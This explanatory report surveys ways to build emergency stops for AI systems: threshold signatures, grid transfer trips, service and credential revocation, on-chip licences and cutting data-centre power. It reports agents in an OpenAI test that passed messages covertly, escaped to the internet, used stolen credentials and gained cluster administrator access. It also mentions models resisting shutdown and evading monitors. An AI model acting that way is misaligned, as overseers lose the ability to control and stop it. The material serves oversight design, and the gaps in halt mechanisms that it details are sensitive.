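If a system relies on a single signing key, anyone who steals it can authorise anything. If the issuer loses every copy, equipment that needs permission to run stops permanently. Petrie proposes backups to protect against loss and a quorum of several independent parties, who must cooperate, to protect against theft.

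*Time to Standardize Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Davidson and colleagues, 2019) shows how to split a secret among five friends so that any three can recover it. In its toy example, the secret is 6, which is the value at x = 0 of the curve p(x) = 6 + 9x + 8x², keeping only the remainder after division by 11. The friends receive one value each, from p(1) to p(5), and these are 1, 1, 6, 5 and 9.

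Any three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three friends can calculate p(0). For friends 1, 2 and 3 the formula is 3p(1) − 3p(2) + p(3), which gives 3 − 3 + 6 = 6. Two friends learn nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret there is a curve through both of their points.

Reassembling a real key to sign with it would bring back the original weakness, because someone would briefly hold the whole key. NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives*, a 2019 report from the US standards institute, describes ways to sign without reassembling the key. In a simple version based on RSA, a common signature method, three parties hold numbers d₁, d₂ and d₃ that add up to the private key d in the method's modular arithmetic. Each party raises the message m to the power of its own number. Multiplying the three results gives m^(d₁+d₂+d₃), which equals m^d, the signature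 the whole key would have produced. This version needs all three parties, but others work with any k of n parties.

Alternatively, each keyholder can use a separate key. This shows who signed, and the rules can require a signature from each of several groups, such as the site's operator and its regulator. Standards for threshold methods are still in progress. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out what NIST wants from developers, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks for September and October 2026.

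The number of signatures required matters more here than the choice of cryptography. Suppose five people hold keys, and each is unavailable 10% of the time and has a 1% chance of having their key controlled by an attacker. These figures are illustrative and assume that the five people are independent. A rule that requires three signatures fails if at least three people are unavailable, which has a probability of 10×0.1³×0.9² + 5×0.1⁴×0.9 + 0.1⁵, or 0.86%.

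| Signatures required | Too few keyholders available | Enough keyholders compromised |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Two of five | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three of five | 1 in 117 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Five of five | 1 in 2.4 | 1 in 10 billion |

If the signatures authorise a command to stop, the middle column is the chance that nobody can issue a halt order when one is needed, and the right-hand column is the chance that attackers can issue a wrongful one. Requiring all five signatures makes wrongful use almost impossible, but the switch would fail in two emergencies out of five. Requiring only one makes the switch highly available but far too easy to abuse. Three of five is the conventional compromise, though two of five may suit an emergency stop better. It is about 19 times less likely than three of five to fail when needed, and the chance of wrongful use is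 still only about one in a thousand.

Under permission to run, signatures are needed to keep the system running, not to halt it. If three of five signatories must approve, any three can halt it by refusing. In general, if k of n must approve, n − k + 1 refusals are enough. With five signatories, the number of refusals needed ranges from one, if all five must approve, to five, if any one can approve alone.

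The columns in the table also change meaning. If too few keyholders are available, the system now halts without anyone ordering it. If people had to renew approval to run each day, the three-of-five rule would cause about three such halts a year, each at every site simultaneously. If enough keyholders are compromised, attackers can now keep a system running after the rightful keyholders have decided to halt it.

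Nobody would sign a renewal by hand every 10 minutes, so each keyholder would presumably run a server that signs automatically until they turn it off. When people sign by hand, an absent keyholder counts as a refusal, and two absences mean that one more person can halt everything. With automatic signing, an absent keyholder counts as an approval, and the one-in-117 chance is again a chance of failing to act. Unless the design settles this in advance, keyholders could misunderstand what happens when they are away.

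All these probabilities are optimistic because real keyholders are not independent. If 1% of emergencies knocked out the phones of all five, the one-of-five rule would fail about once in 100 emergencies instead of once in 100,000. A flaw in a storage device that all five used could compromise them together. Brandão and colleagues warn that a threshold alone does not guarantee better security, partly because it gives an attacker more places to attack.

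### Direct transfer trip

Power companies already send stop commands between sites. In a direct transfer trip, opening a circuit breaker at one substation sends a command that opens another breaker elsewhere, disconnecting a second substation or a generator. Ropp (2025), in *Direct Transfer Trip With Distributed Energy Resources, and Alternatives*, explains why small generators such as solar farms need it. If a fault makes the utility open its breaker, the solar farm may keep feeding the line, which could leave a fallen wire live. The command disconnects the farm as well.

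A trip signal can disconnect a generator quickly. The strictest utility that Ropp consulted wanted generators disconnected within 160 milliseconds, while others allowed up to five seconds. Detecting a fault can take less than 50 milliseconds, and he estimates that the rest of the operation takes only a few milliseconds more. GE Vernova advertises a wireless system that sends a trip signal to as many as seven sites in 30 milliseconds. Each site then sends back a message confirming that it has tripped.

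A similar link could let a data centre and its generator send trip commands to each other. This is an inference from grid practice, where such links were designed to handle faults rather than attacks. Utilities often require a dedicated telephone or fibre-optic line, mainly for speed and reliability. A private line also makes forgery harder, but a signal that can stop a power station and a data centre should also be signed.

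Ropp lists several drawbacks. In New York, an installation costs from $25,000 for radio to $410,000 for fibre, which is a burden for a small solar farm but not for a large data centre. A more serious problem for a kill switch is that each link usually joins only two points, and the command goes out only if the first breaker trips. If someone cut power to a data centre by opening a breaker further up the grid, outside the scheme, the data centre would receive no halt signal, and its batteries and turbines would take over.

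Utilities dislike depending on other people's equipment. Ropp often heard that "Utility systems must be protected by utility equipment", and data centre owners may be just as reluctant to depend on a utility's signal. Each company could keep control of its own breakers and agree in advance which signed orders it would act on.

The electricity industry also uses a form of permission to run, called power line carrier permissive. A transmitter sends a signal along the power line, and each generator may operate only while it receives the signal. Opening a breaker interrupts the signal, so the generators disconnect. One transmitter can cover all the generators on a circuit, but if it fails, they all disconnect. Utilities can add backup transmitters at extra cost. A power line is a better carrier than the internet for this purpose because blocking its signal has the same effect as a halt order,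 whereas blocking a command to stop would be an attack on it.

Siemens' *New Intelligent Direct Transfer Trip Over Cellular* describes a compromise for unreliable wireless links. When contact drops, the generator stays connected but monitors the local electricity supply, and disconnects if it detects signs of a fault or an open breaker. A data centre that lost its link could likewise monitor for suspicious activity and halt sooner if it detected any. This would reduce false halts, but a capable system that cut the link might also avoid looking suspicious, so the data centre would still have to halt at expiry.

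### What each site does with the signal

The invented cause-and-effect table below covers a data centre, the substation that connects it to the grid, an on-site power plant and a group of satellites that run part of the service.

| Event | Data centre | Substation | Power plant | Satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed halt order, entered at any site | Stops the servers and isolates the batteries | Opens the line to the site | Disconnects the server halls and stops the turbines | Stop the AI processors and keep the radio on |
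| Permission to run expires at the data centre | Stops the servers and isolates the batteries | No change | Reduces output | No change |
| Cooling fails in the data centre | Stops the affected halls | No change | Reduces output | No change |
| Fault on the grid line | Keeps running | Opens the line | Supplies the site alone | No change |
| Turbine fault | Runs on batteries, then on the grid | Keeps the line closed | Stops the turbine | No change |
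| Report that another site has stopped | Records it | Records it | Records it | Records it |

Only the case in the first row stops everything. If permission expires at the data centre alone, the most likely cause is a broken link, so only the data centre halts. If the issuer has stopped renewing permissions, those at the other sites, including the satellites, will expire too. The satellites' permissions may last longer because satellites are out of radio contact for part of each orbit.

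A halt that needs signatures from three of five keyholders could be as slow as the neighbouring platforms were to shut down during the Piper Alpha fire. One option would be to let a single authorised person at any of the four sites sign a one-hour halt, and to require all three signatures to keep the system off for longer. A compromised key could then cause an hour's outage at these sites, but that risk may be acceptable if it allows a quick stop.

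### Loops between the sites

Two-way links can leave both sites unable to restart, which a single command cannot do. Suppose the data centre and the power plant each treat a stop at the other as an emergency. A cooling pump fails and the data centre stops. The power plant receives the stop signal, shuts down its turbines and sends a stop signal back. The engineers repair the pump, but they cannot restart the servers while the power plant's signal is active, and they cannot restart the turbines while the data centre is stopped.

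Grid engineers face a version of this problem. On some transmission lines, the protective relay at each end trips its breaker quickly only if it detects a fault and receives a permission signal from the relay at the other end. If the breaker at one end is already open, the relay there detects no fault and sends no permission. Engineers therefore let that relay echo any permission signal it receives back to the sender. The manual *Line differential protection RED650 2.2 IEC* warns that if both ends echo, a spurious signal can circulate between them. It generally advises against using echo at both ends, and the equipment limits each echo to 200 milliseconds to prevent a continuous lock-up.

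The Relay Work Group at WECC, which oversees grid reliability in western North America, wrote the *Application Guide for Echo Keying Logic on Permissive Overreaching Transfer Trip Schemes* (2021) because echo schemes with too little protection against unwanted trips had contributed to several disturbances. The guide also covers a fault on one of two parallel lines, where a breaker opening can suddenly reverse the current in the healthy line. A relay that had been blocking a trip must then keep blocking for a short time, usually at least as long as a signal takes to cross the link, or an outdated permission from the far end could trip the healthy line.

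A halt system could break the loop with four measures:

- **Cause codes.** Every message states why the site stopped and, for a halt order, the order's number. The power plant can then distinguish a failed pump from a halt order, and it takes no further action if an order it has already obeyed comes back.
- **One-way rules.** Orders trigger stops, and reports that a site has stopped trigger nothing. GE Vernova's equipment already sends the trip command and the confirmation as separate messages.
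- **Delays.** After acting on a signal, a site ignores returning copies for longer than the round trip takes.
- **Latching.** The manual reset that industrial plants use also keeps a flickering signal from switching a site on and off.

Some of these measures are weak on their own. A delay of 200 milliseconds is enough between two ends of a power line, but a satellite might pass on an old order an hour later, when it regains radio contact. Only the order number would show that the order was old. Latching without cause codes would make the deadlock in the example permanent, because each site would hold its stop in response to the other's. A site should therefore latch only in response to the original order, not to a neighbour's stop.

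Restarting needs as much care as halting. A signed release could include the number of the halt order it cancels, so that it does not also lift another order issued in the meantime. The power plant would have to restart before the data centre it supplies.

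## Stopping the computation: services, servers and chips

An operator can stop an AI system without cutting the power. The options range from limiting one customer's account to disabling the chips. A selective stop harms fewer bystanders, but it usually relies on software that the AI system may have compromised. The times in the table are estimates based on how such systems normally work, and the last row describes a proposal.

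| Stop | Who can act | Time to take effect | What survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit or suspend an account | The AI company or cloud provider | Seconds | The model, and everyone else's use of it |
| Revoke credentials | Whoever issued them | Seconds to hours | The running program, and credentials from other sources |
| Stop jobs | The cluster's operator | Seconds to minutes | The saved model, and copies on other machines |
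| Disconnect a cluster | The site's network staff | Seconds to minutes | The programs inside the cluster |
| Withhold chip licences | The licensing authority | Hours to days | Stored models, and chips without the mechanism |

### Suspending a service

Customers usually reach a large AI model through an account, so the company that runs the model can slow or cut off one customer without affecting the rest. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the controls that Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google offer for models in use. Anthropic, for example, allows 50 requests a minute in its first customer tier and 4,000 in its fourth, so moving a customer from the fourth tier to the first would cut that customer's maximum rate 80-fold. This would do little to stop work already under way, because a single request can start an agent on hours of work.

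Ansari's list of 20 mechanisms includes an off-switch with four parts: limiting a customer's access, suspending it, retiring a version of the model, and shutting down the whole platform. The four companies offer it only partially. Anthropic has a documented procedure for throttling, then suspending, then terminating a customer's access. OpenAI emails customers before it retires a model, which suits planned upgrades better than emergencies. The procedures Ansari describes cover accounts and model versions, but not the emergency shutdown of a platform.

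Ansari still rates the off-switch "currently deployable", along with 14 other mechanisms. The label means that a major provider already has the underlying technology in production. For the off-switch, Ansari also assumes that the company running the model cooperates. Ansari rates 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a state that runs the model itself, and the other three only partly effective. Anyone who can retrain a copy of the model can remove the safeguards built into it, although outside controls, such as the gateway that handles customers' requests, may survive.

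The adversaries Ansari considers are all people or organisations: developers, companies that deploy models, users, and anyone who retrains a model. A model that acts against its own operator is a different problem. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were running in internal tests at OpenAI, so there was no customer account to suspend.

### Revoking credentials and stopping jobs

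An agent needs credentials, such as passwords and access keys, to use other systems. Revoking them leaves the agent running but locks it out of those systems. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes Agent Kill Switch, a product from the Salesforce-owned software company MuleSoft. An operator can use it to halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account, and it then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the halt works even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios cites no independent test.

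Revoking credentials achieved little at OpenAI. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, and responders traced it to agents in a cybersecurity test. The agents were exchanging messages through a server that OpenAI had set up to supply them with software packages. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity crashed the server, OpenAI took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials.

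Testing resumed on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet through a different flaw, and on 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed online. OpenAI had not issued those credentials, so it could not revoke them itself.

Stopping the jobs would have gone further. A job is a program that a cluster's management software has assigned to particular machines, and an operator can usually end it with one command. The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company began stopping the test runs on 19 July, 22 days after the June alert. Ending a job does not remove files it has written elsewhere. The agents had left notes for one another, and some had continued others' work, so responders would also need to find and isolate such files.

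By 19 July, the agents had also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters, which might have let them restart jobs or block the command that ends those jobs. In some laboratory tests, models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so shutting down a model should not depend on its cooperation.

### OpenAI's shutdown procedures

After the incident, OpenAI connected its monitoring to a system that alerts staff. The monitors examine a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour who can end the experiment. If the teams cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

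A pause could therefore take about an hour if the monitors detect the problem and the staff respond. The more important change is that the staff must now show that an alert is false if they want a test to continue, so they can't continue one when they are unsure. In June, the test continued because they saw no need to stop it.

Other measures were not yet in place in August 2026. OpenAI was working on a way to end tests automatically if paged staff did not respond within "a short period of time", which it did not define. It was also developing tools to find and halt tests across the company by workload, agent or type of test. It planned to decide who could pause or end an activity, isolate systems and approve a restart. A halt order still had to come from a person, though OpenAI described "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as an end goal.

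All of this depends on detection. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research by Anthropic and others that found a model's chain of thought does not always reflect its real goals. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki told reporters that the company designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions there. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the company made this estimate after it knew what the agents had done.

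Axios reports that Anthropic ran 40 simulated attacks through ten trials of its own monitoring. Twenty of the attacks went undetected in all ten trials, and only eight were caught every time. Making the shutdown automatic would not help against an undetected attack.

### Disconnecting a cluster

If the management software is compromised, network staff can isolate the whole cluster by closing its connections at the firewalls or unplugging the cables. The programs inside keep running, and every other user of the cluster loses access too.

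Disconnecting a cluster completely means closing shared services, storage systems and private links to other sites, as well as the direct internet connection. OpenAI's agents had no direct connection to the internet, but they could reach the server that supplied software packages, and that server could reach the internet.

OpenAI says it is putting two independent layers of network isolation around its riskier workloads, one at each isolated test environment and one at the cluster. It is also adding controls to keep a compromised program from changing its own network boundary. These controls restrict traffic during normal operation, but operators could use the same boundaries for an emergency disconnection. Staff would still need a separate management link to shut down the programs inside.

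### Petrie's off-switch inside the chip

All the stops so far require access to the site or to the software that runs there. A licence built into the chip could work even if nobody knew where the chip was. Petrie proposes scattering thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each AI chip. Each block controls something the chip cannot do without, such as addition or the switch that routes data left or right. The blocks are the final elements, and each one requires its own permission to run:

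1. When the chip powers on, each block has a usage allowance of zero, and the logic it controls does not work.
2. The block requests a licence with a fresh random number, the nonce that prevents replays. The chip's owner would probably pass the request on to the authoriser.
3. When a validly signed licence comes back, the block adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
4. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops the logic it controls until a new licence arrives.

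How quickly a chip stops depends on how much computation each licence allows. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes two licences per block per day. If each licence covered half a day at full speed, a chip could run for up to 12 hours after its last licence, or 24 hours at half speed.

Cutting the power would make the halt much faster, because a chip's allowance returns to zero when it powers on. An authority could stop issuing licences and then have the data centre's electricity switched off for a moment, and the chips would not work when the power returned. Petrie does not propose this, but it would avoid the need for a long blackout. The drawback is that the whole data centre would have to wait for new licences after every accidental power cut.

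The circuits would be small. Petrie estimates that each block needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.

The chip would also have to send out very little data, although Petrie's figures are not quite consistent. He says it would send about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. At 16 bytes per block, that is enough for about 600 blocks, while 10,000 blocks would need 160 kilobytes. Either amount is tiny for a data centre with an internet connection, but the operators of an isolated data centre might object to sending out any data, because random numbers look much like encrypted secrets.

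#### The security argument

Attackers usually need to find only one weakness. Petrie's design is meant to reverse this advantage, because an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the logic they control. For example, if an attacker had to disable 1,000 blocks and had an independent 99% chance of success with each one, the chance of unlocking the whole chip would be 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

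It is plausible that some physical attacks would succeed or fail on each block independently. An attacker could use a focused ion beam, a tool for cutting and rewiring circuits, but Petrie says that the features on advanced chips are smaller than most such tools can resolve. An attacker could also disturb the voltage when a block checks its licence, but if the blocks made their checks at random times, one disturbance would not affect them all. Petrie's goal is to prevent unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, for instance by a secret project with a billion dollars. Someone who spent months unlocking a single chip would not defeat that goal.

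A flaw shared by all the blocks, such as a faulty signature check, would defeat every block at once. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that use different cryptography and some that use none and instead check parts of a long secret shared in advance. He also suggests separate signing keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would not unlock them all.

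#### What nobody has built

Petrie's design has not been built. Leading chip designers would have to support it and fit thousands of extra circuits into an already difficult layout, along with the logic that collects the random numbers and delivers each licence to the right block. Faulty blocks could disable chips in legitimate use. Outsiders would have to inspect the design and the manufacturing before they could trust either, and Petrie leaves open who would decide when to grant a licence.

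Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, doubts that 40,000 transistors per block would be enough. Circuits in smartcards and payment terminals need extra area to stop attackers from working out secrets from power use or disrupting the checks. If each block needed ten times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use about 5% of an H100's transistors. That would be expensive but not obviously prohibitive, and a design with 1,000 blocks would use only 0.5%.

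### How close chip controls are

Ansari's hardware paper rates 20 mechanisms on the same four-point scale as *Beyond Training*. Cloud providers can already deny customers access to computing, but Ansari judges that off-switches inside chips still need research and development. The paper cites an estimate that leading firms would take 18 months to four years to develop such hardware and that it would take another four years to become widespread, so a programme that started now would take five and a half to eight years in total.

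In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic. They propose a "Compute Pause Button", a set of technical and legal controls that would prevent anyone from training a model with more than an agreed amount of computation. Some of the technical controls overlap with those in Ansari's paper.

| Control | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ansari |
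|---|---|---|
| Licences using security features already on chips | Within a year through firmware, but easy to tamper with | Near-term, without strong protection against attackers |
| Licences or limits in tamper-resistant hardware | Several years of research | Needs research and development |
| Limits on connecting chips into large clusters | Less than a year of research | Near-term with outside equipment, speculative inside the chip |

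The two papers largely agree on how mature the technology is but differ on whether an early, weak version would be useful. Al Ramiah and colleagues argue that credible mechanisms already exist and that governments should start building the system now. Ansari emphasises that the mechanisms a treaty would most need are the least mature.

The usefulness of a weak version depends on whom it has to stop. Ansari expects commercial firms to attack mainly the software, and existing protections such as signed firmware can make that harder. A state could take chips apart in a laboratory, but doing this to thousands would be impractical. Ansari worries more that a state could insert a flaw during design or manufacture, which would affect a whole production run. The paper's standard for success is tamper evidence, which requires an attack to leave traces that inspectors can find. That may be enough for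 a treaty, but it would not help in an emergency to learn later that someone had disabled the switch.

A cap on training would not work as an emergency stop, because it would leave a finished model running. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to prevent dangerous models from being trained, but their proposed licences could also stop finished ones, because the authority could refuse to renew the licence for any chip, whatever it was computing. They admit that a developer might get around limits on individual chips by splitting a large training run into smaller ones. Their proposal to limit the connections between chips has a similar weakness, since newer training methods need far less communication.

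### Nvidia's objection

In August 2025, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote on the company's blog that its chips had no kill switches and should not have them. He argued that a switch built into hardware would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile governments could exploit, and that it would damage trust in American technology. He also rejected the comparison between kill switches and features that let people find or erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner controls those features.

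Advocates of chip licences have answers to part of this. They propose an open mechanism, whereas Reber was warning about hidden ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues want the secure hardware's design to be open source so that every party can inspect it. In Petrie's main design, the chip holds no secret to steal, and a quorum of keyholders would prevent any government or company from controlling the switch alone.

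Reber's objection is still strong where the attacker wants to stop chips rather than unlock them. An attacker could do this by destroying every copy of the signing keys. Backups make that less likely, but chips without a switch are not vulnerable to it. Openness also does not answer his point about ownership, because under any of these proposals someone other than the owner decides whether the chip works. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving that power to the few that produce them.

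### Chips already sold

Building off-switches into new chips would not affect the chips already in use. Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, and every new chip had an off-switch from a certain date, the older chips would provide a quarter of the total computing power after 20 months and about 4% after four years. This simple calculation assumes that nobody retires old chips.

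The older chips' share of computing power would shrink, but they would still provide as much as they did on the day the rule took effect, enough to run any model they can run today. A firmware update could add licences to some of them sooner, but an owner who wanted to avoid the switch would have good reason to refuse the update or undo it.

### Work that moves or has no centre

*Distributed and Decentralised Training*, by Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), distinguishes decentralised training from distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates several data centres to train a model. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way, as Google did Gemini 1.5. Usually, each site trains its own copy of the model on part of the data, and the sites regularly combine the results. Stopping one site therefore leaves complete copies at the others. The coordinating company can still order every site to stop,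 so a halt order should name the system as well as the building. An order to halt a model in use should also name both, because cloud software can send customers' requests to another region when one fails.

In decentralised training, volunteers or businesses contribute computers over the internet, and the machines share the work without a central coordinator. If one machine fails, the others can continue and accept a replacement, so a halt signal to one participant would barely interrupt the run. By 2025, several start-ups had trained models with about 10 billion parameters on chips on different continents, although these performed worse than other models of similar size. Training one of these models, INTELLECT-1, required the machines to synchronise only once every 38 minutes.

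When Kryś and colleagues wrote, no training system was fully decentralised. Most networks still had a server that combined the results or an organisation that assigned the work, so the authorities would have somewhere to send a halt order. But some developers had said they wanted to remove those central points, and people in the field had recognised that this would leave no off-switch.

Service-level controls cannot stop open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because the developer can suspend its own service but cannot recall the copies. Kryś and colleagues point out that running such a model at scale still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large clusters, so authorities could act against the data centres instead. This is much less useful for small models. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari notes that there is no shared system for monitoring models on people's own computers,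 so the remaining option is to build controls into the hardware. Those controls would have to cover consumer graphics cards as well as data-centre chips, or a network of home computers could keep running after every licensed chip had stopped.

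## Cutting a data centre's electricity

Cutting the electricity to a data centre's servers stops every chip at the site, including older chips that no licence covers. Disconnecting the site from the grid is usually not enough, because the servers keep running on backup power.

### From the power line to the chip

In a typical data centre that draws 100 megawatts, a 138,000-volt transmission line ends at a substation on the edge of the site, where transformers lower the voltage to 34,500. Switchgear, a bank of large circuit breakers, divides the supply among the buildings. More transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts, and the power then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a set of power converters with batteries attached. Distribution units carry it to the racks, where further equipment converts it to direct current at the roughly one volt that chips use.

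Backup generators connect between the substation and the UPS, and a power plant on the site would normally connect at the switchgear. A breaker stops the servers only if it sits between them and every source of power, so it must come after the UPS. Some newer racks also contain small batteries, which can keep the servers running for a few minutes after that breaker opens.

### When the grid connection opens

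Suppose the utility opens the line to this data centre and nobody does anything else. The times below are typical and vary between sites.

| Time after the line opens | What happens |
|---|---|
| First 20 milliseconds | The batteries take over, and capacitors in the servers' power supplies cover any brief gap |
| 1 to 5 seconds | The control system waits in case the grid returns, then starts the generators |
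| 10 to 20 seconds | The generators reach full speed and a steady voltage |
| 20 to 60 seconds | The generators take over the load in steps, and the chillers restart |
| A few minutes | The generators carry the whole site and recharge the batteries |
| Hours to days | The generators run on stored fuel, then on deliveries |

The servers keep computing throughout this sequence. In a common UPS design, the servers' power always passes through the converters, so the batteries take over without a gap. The batteries often last about five minutes at full load, several times longer than the generators need to take over.

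A large diesel generator burns roughly 0.26 litres for each kilowatt-hour, so the whole site would use about 26,000 litres an hour. A two-day reserve would be about 1.25 million litres. Authorities could turn back the fuel tankers, but the servers might run for two days before the blockade had any effect.

In July 2026, a transmission fault in Ashburn, Virginia, led data centres to move more than 3 gigawatts of load from the grid to backup systems, according to pv magazine's *Flexing their intelligence* (2026). If someone had caused the fault to halt the computing, it would have achieved very little.

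Some AI sites have less protection against power cuts. In 2025, Microsoft said it had left out on-site generators and uninterruptible power supplies for the AI chips at its Fairwater data centre in Atlanta, because the local grid was reliable enough. Cutting the grid power to those chips would stop them. Companies can go without backup power more easily for training than for a service that customers are using, since an interrupted training run can resume from its last saved state.

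Other sites hardly depend on the grid. Gaffney's *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* describes dozens of temporary gas turbines that power the expansion of Elon Musk's AI company near Memphis.

### Blocking every source of power

A real stop has to disconnect the UPS from the servers or block everything that feeds the UPS. The two methods work best together.

Large data centres often give each server two separate feeds so that it keeps running if either one fails, which means a halt has to cut both. If the illustrative site has 40 blocks of servers that draw 2.5 megawatts each, it has 80 breakers between the UPS and the racks. If each breaker fails to open once in a thousand attempts, independently of the others, the chance that all 80 open is 0.999⁸⁰, or about 92%. In roughly one halt in 13, at least one block would keep running, with enough power for nearly 1,800 AI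 chips, assuming 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling.

Cutting off the grid line, the generators and any on-site power plant at the same moment solves most of this problem, because a block with a stuck breaker would then have only about five minutes of battery power. Cutting off those sources without opening the UPS breakers would also stop the site, but the AI system would have five minutes' warning.

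In *Proposal for an Automatic AI Circuit Breaker System*, Rosenfeld (2026) calls for a more radical design, with simple mechanical breakers on the power inputs of the equipment itself. There, they would cut off power from batteries and generators as well as the grid. The breakers would have no internet connection, and in an emergency they would trip automatically and cut power to the internet. However, an unconnected breaker can react only to what it can measure locally, and a dangerous AI system may draw the same current as a harmless one.

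### The emergency power-off button

Many computer rooms already have a control that cuts off the batteries. Article 645 of the US National Electrical Code, a model code that states and cities adopt as law, lets builders use more flexible wiring in a computer room, for example under a raised floor, if they meet certain conditions. One condition is a control that disconnects all the electronic equipment in the room or in a marked zone. The control must also disconnect a UPS battery in the room from its load. Builders who follow the code's ordinary wiring rules can leave the control out.

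It is meant to protect people in a fire. If the utility alone cut the supply, the UPS would keep the cables live while firefighters sprayed water on them. The code also requires a control that stops the room's ventilation and closes the fire dampers, so that the fans do not feed the fire or spread smoke. Staff and firefighters must be able to reach the controls easily.

Reports of accidental operation are mostly anecdotal, but the accidents are common enough to affect the design. People have pressed the button thinking it opened the door, and technicians have set it off during maintenance. Recent editions of the code expressly allow covers and other extra protection against unintended use. They also let some critical sites omit the remote control if they have an approved shutdown procedure, qualified staff on duty at all times, and suitable smoke detection and fire suppression.

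A cover over an emergency power-off button does not stop someone who means to press it. In April 2007, a contract worker at the California Independent System Operator, which runs most of the state's grid, broke the glass over one and pressed it. He blacked out the data centre and cut the operator's connection to the electricity market, although customers kept their power.

An emergency power-off button would be a good local part of a kill switch because it needs no network and cuts power downstream of the UPS. But each button typically covers one room or zone, so an operator might have to press dozens to stop a whole campus. Many of these buttons also open the breakers by sending them current, so they don't work if the control circuit has lost power. The valve circuits in industrial plants avoid this problem because they trip when the current stops.

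### An order for shutting down

A fire calls for the ventilation to stop, whereas an AI halt should leave the cooling on until the servers are off. This order for the illustrative site is a proposal, inferred from ordinary data-centre practice:

1. Network staff close the site's external links, so that the system cannot move its work elsewhere.
2. Protective controls block the generators and any on-site power plant from supplying the server halls.
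3. The breakers between the UPS and the racks open, and the servers stop in a fraction of a second.
4. The grid feed to the server halls opens, so that a hall with a stuck breaker has only its batteries left.
5. Pumps and fans keep running until separate meters show that no hall is drawing power.
6. Staff disconnect the batteries and stop the on-site power plant at a safe pace.
7. Staff lock the breakers open and remove the locks by hand once they have a signed release.

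In an emergency, the second, third and fourth steps would happen almost together, and they should not wait for the first if network staff are slow to respond.

Fire detection, fire pumps, emergency lighting and door controls need their own power supply throughout the shutdown. The ventilation in battery rooms does too, because some batteries give off hydrogen. These systems should have no connection that could feed power back to the servers.

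Cooling matters most when a breaker sticks closed and the servers keep running. If a rack gives off 120 kilowatts into 50 litres of water and the cooling stops, the water warms by about 0.6°C every second, or 17°C in half a minute. Chips normally shut themselves down before they overheat, but a halt should not depend on that. Servers give off almost no heat once the current stops, so a data centre does not need the days of cooling that a nuclear reactor does.

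An orderly software shutdown before the third step would save the work in progress, but it would take minutes and depend on servers that the AI system might control. Opening the breakers without warning loses whatever is in memory. A training run that saves its progress every hour would lose half an hour's work on average, which is minor in a serious emergency. Storage systems may need repairs, and other customers in the building could lose more.

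Restoring a data centre's power can do more harm than cutting it. In May 2017, an engineer disconnected the power to a British Airways data centre, and the outage disrupted the journeys of about 75,000 passengers. The head of the airline's parent company blamed the physical damage on the way the power was restored rather than the disconnection. Staff should therefore restore power one block at a time.

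### Existing powers to disconnect large users

Grid operators already disconnect customers when supply runs short, and several governments want new ways to disconnect data centres. None of these arrangements is meant to stop an AI system.

Texas has come closest to a remote switch. Senate Bill 6, which became law in June 2025, directs regulators to set standards for disconnecting large users, including data centres, in grid emergencies, according to Particle.news' *States and Grid Operators Advance Emergency Cutoffs for AI Data Centers*. The law covers sites that draw at least 75 megawatts and connect after 2025, which must have equipment that allows remote disconnection when the grid operator has to cut off customers to prevent a wider blackout. The state's utility commission and grid operator are responsible for the detailed rules.

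When an emergency is near, the Texas law also lets the grid operator tell large users with backup generators either to run them or to reduce demand. Both options help the grid equally, but only reducing demand could stop any computing. A remote disconnection might affect the servers no more than the fault in Ashburn did.

PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states and Washington, DC, proposed that some new data centres should have no guarantee of service in emergencies. According to Particle.news, technology groups and several governors objected, and suggested incentives or letting data centres bring their own generation instead. Kyrylenko (2026) reports in *Federal Regulators Block Data-center Power Restrictions as Grid Faces Blackout Emergency* that in October 2026 US federal regulators rejected a plan to make data centres bear more responsibility during grid shortages.

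Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, is considering requiring data centres to cut their electricity use as a backstop when the grid is under stress. Data Centre Review's *Ofgem considers data centre curtailment during grid stress* says that Ofgem planned to consult in autumn 2026 on whether this is necessary, how it would work and what effects it would have. Ofgem is also exploring a voluntary arrangement that would give data centres an earlier grid connection if they agree to reduce their use. This may suit AI training better than cloud services that have to stay available.

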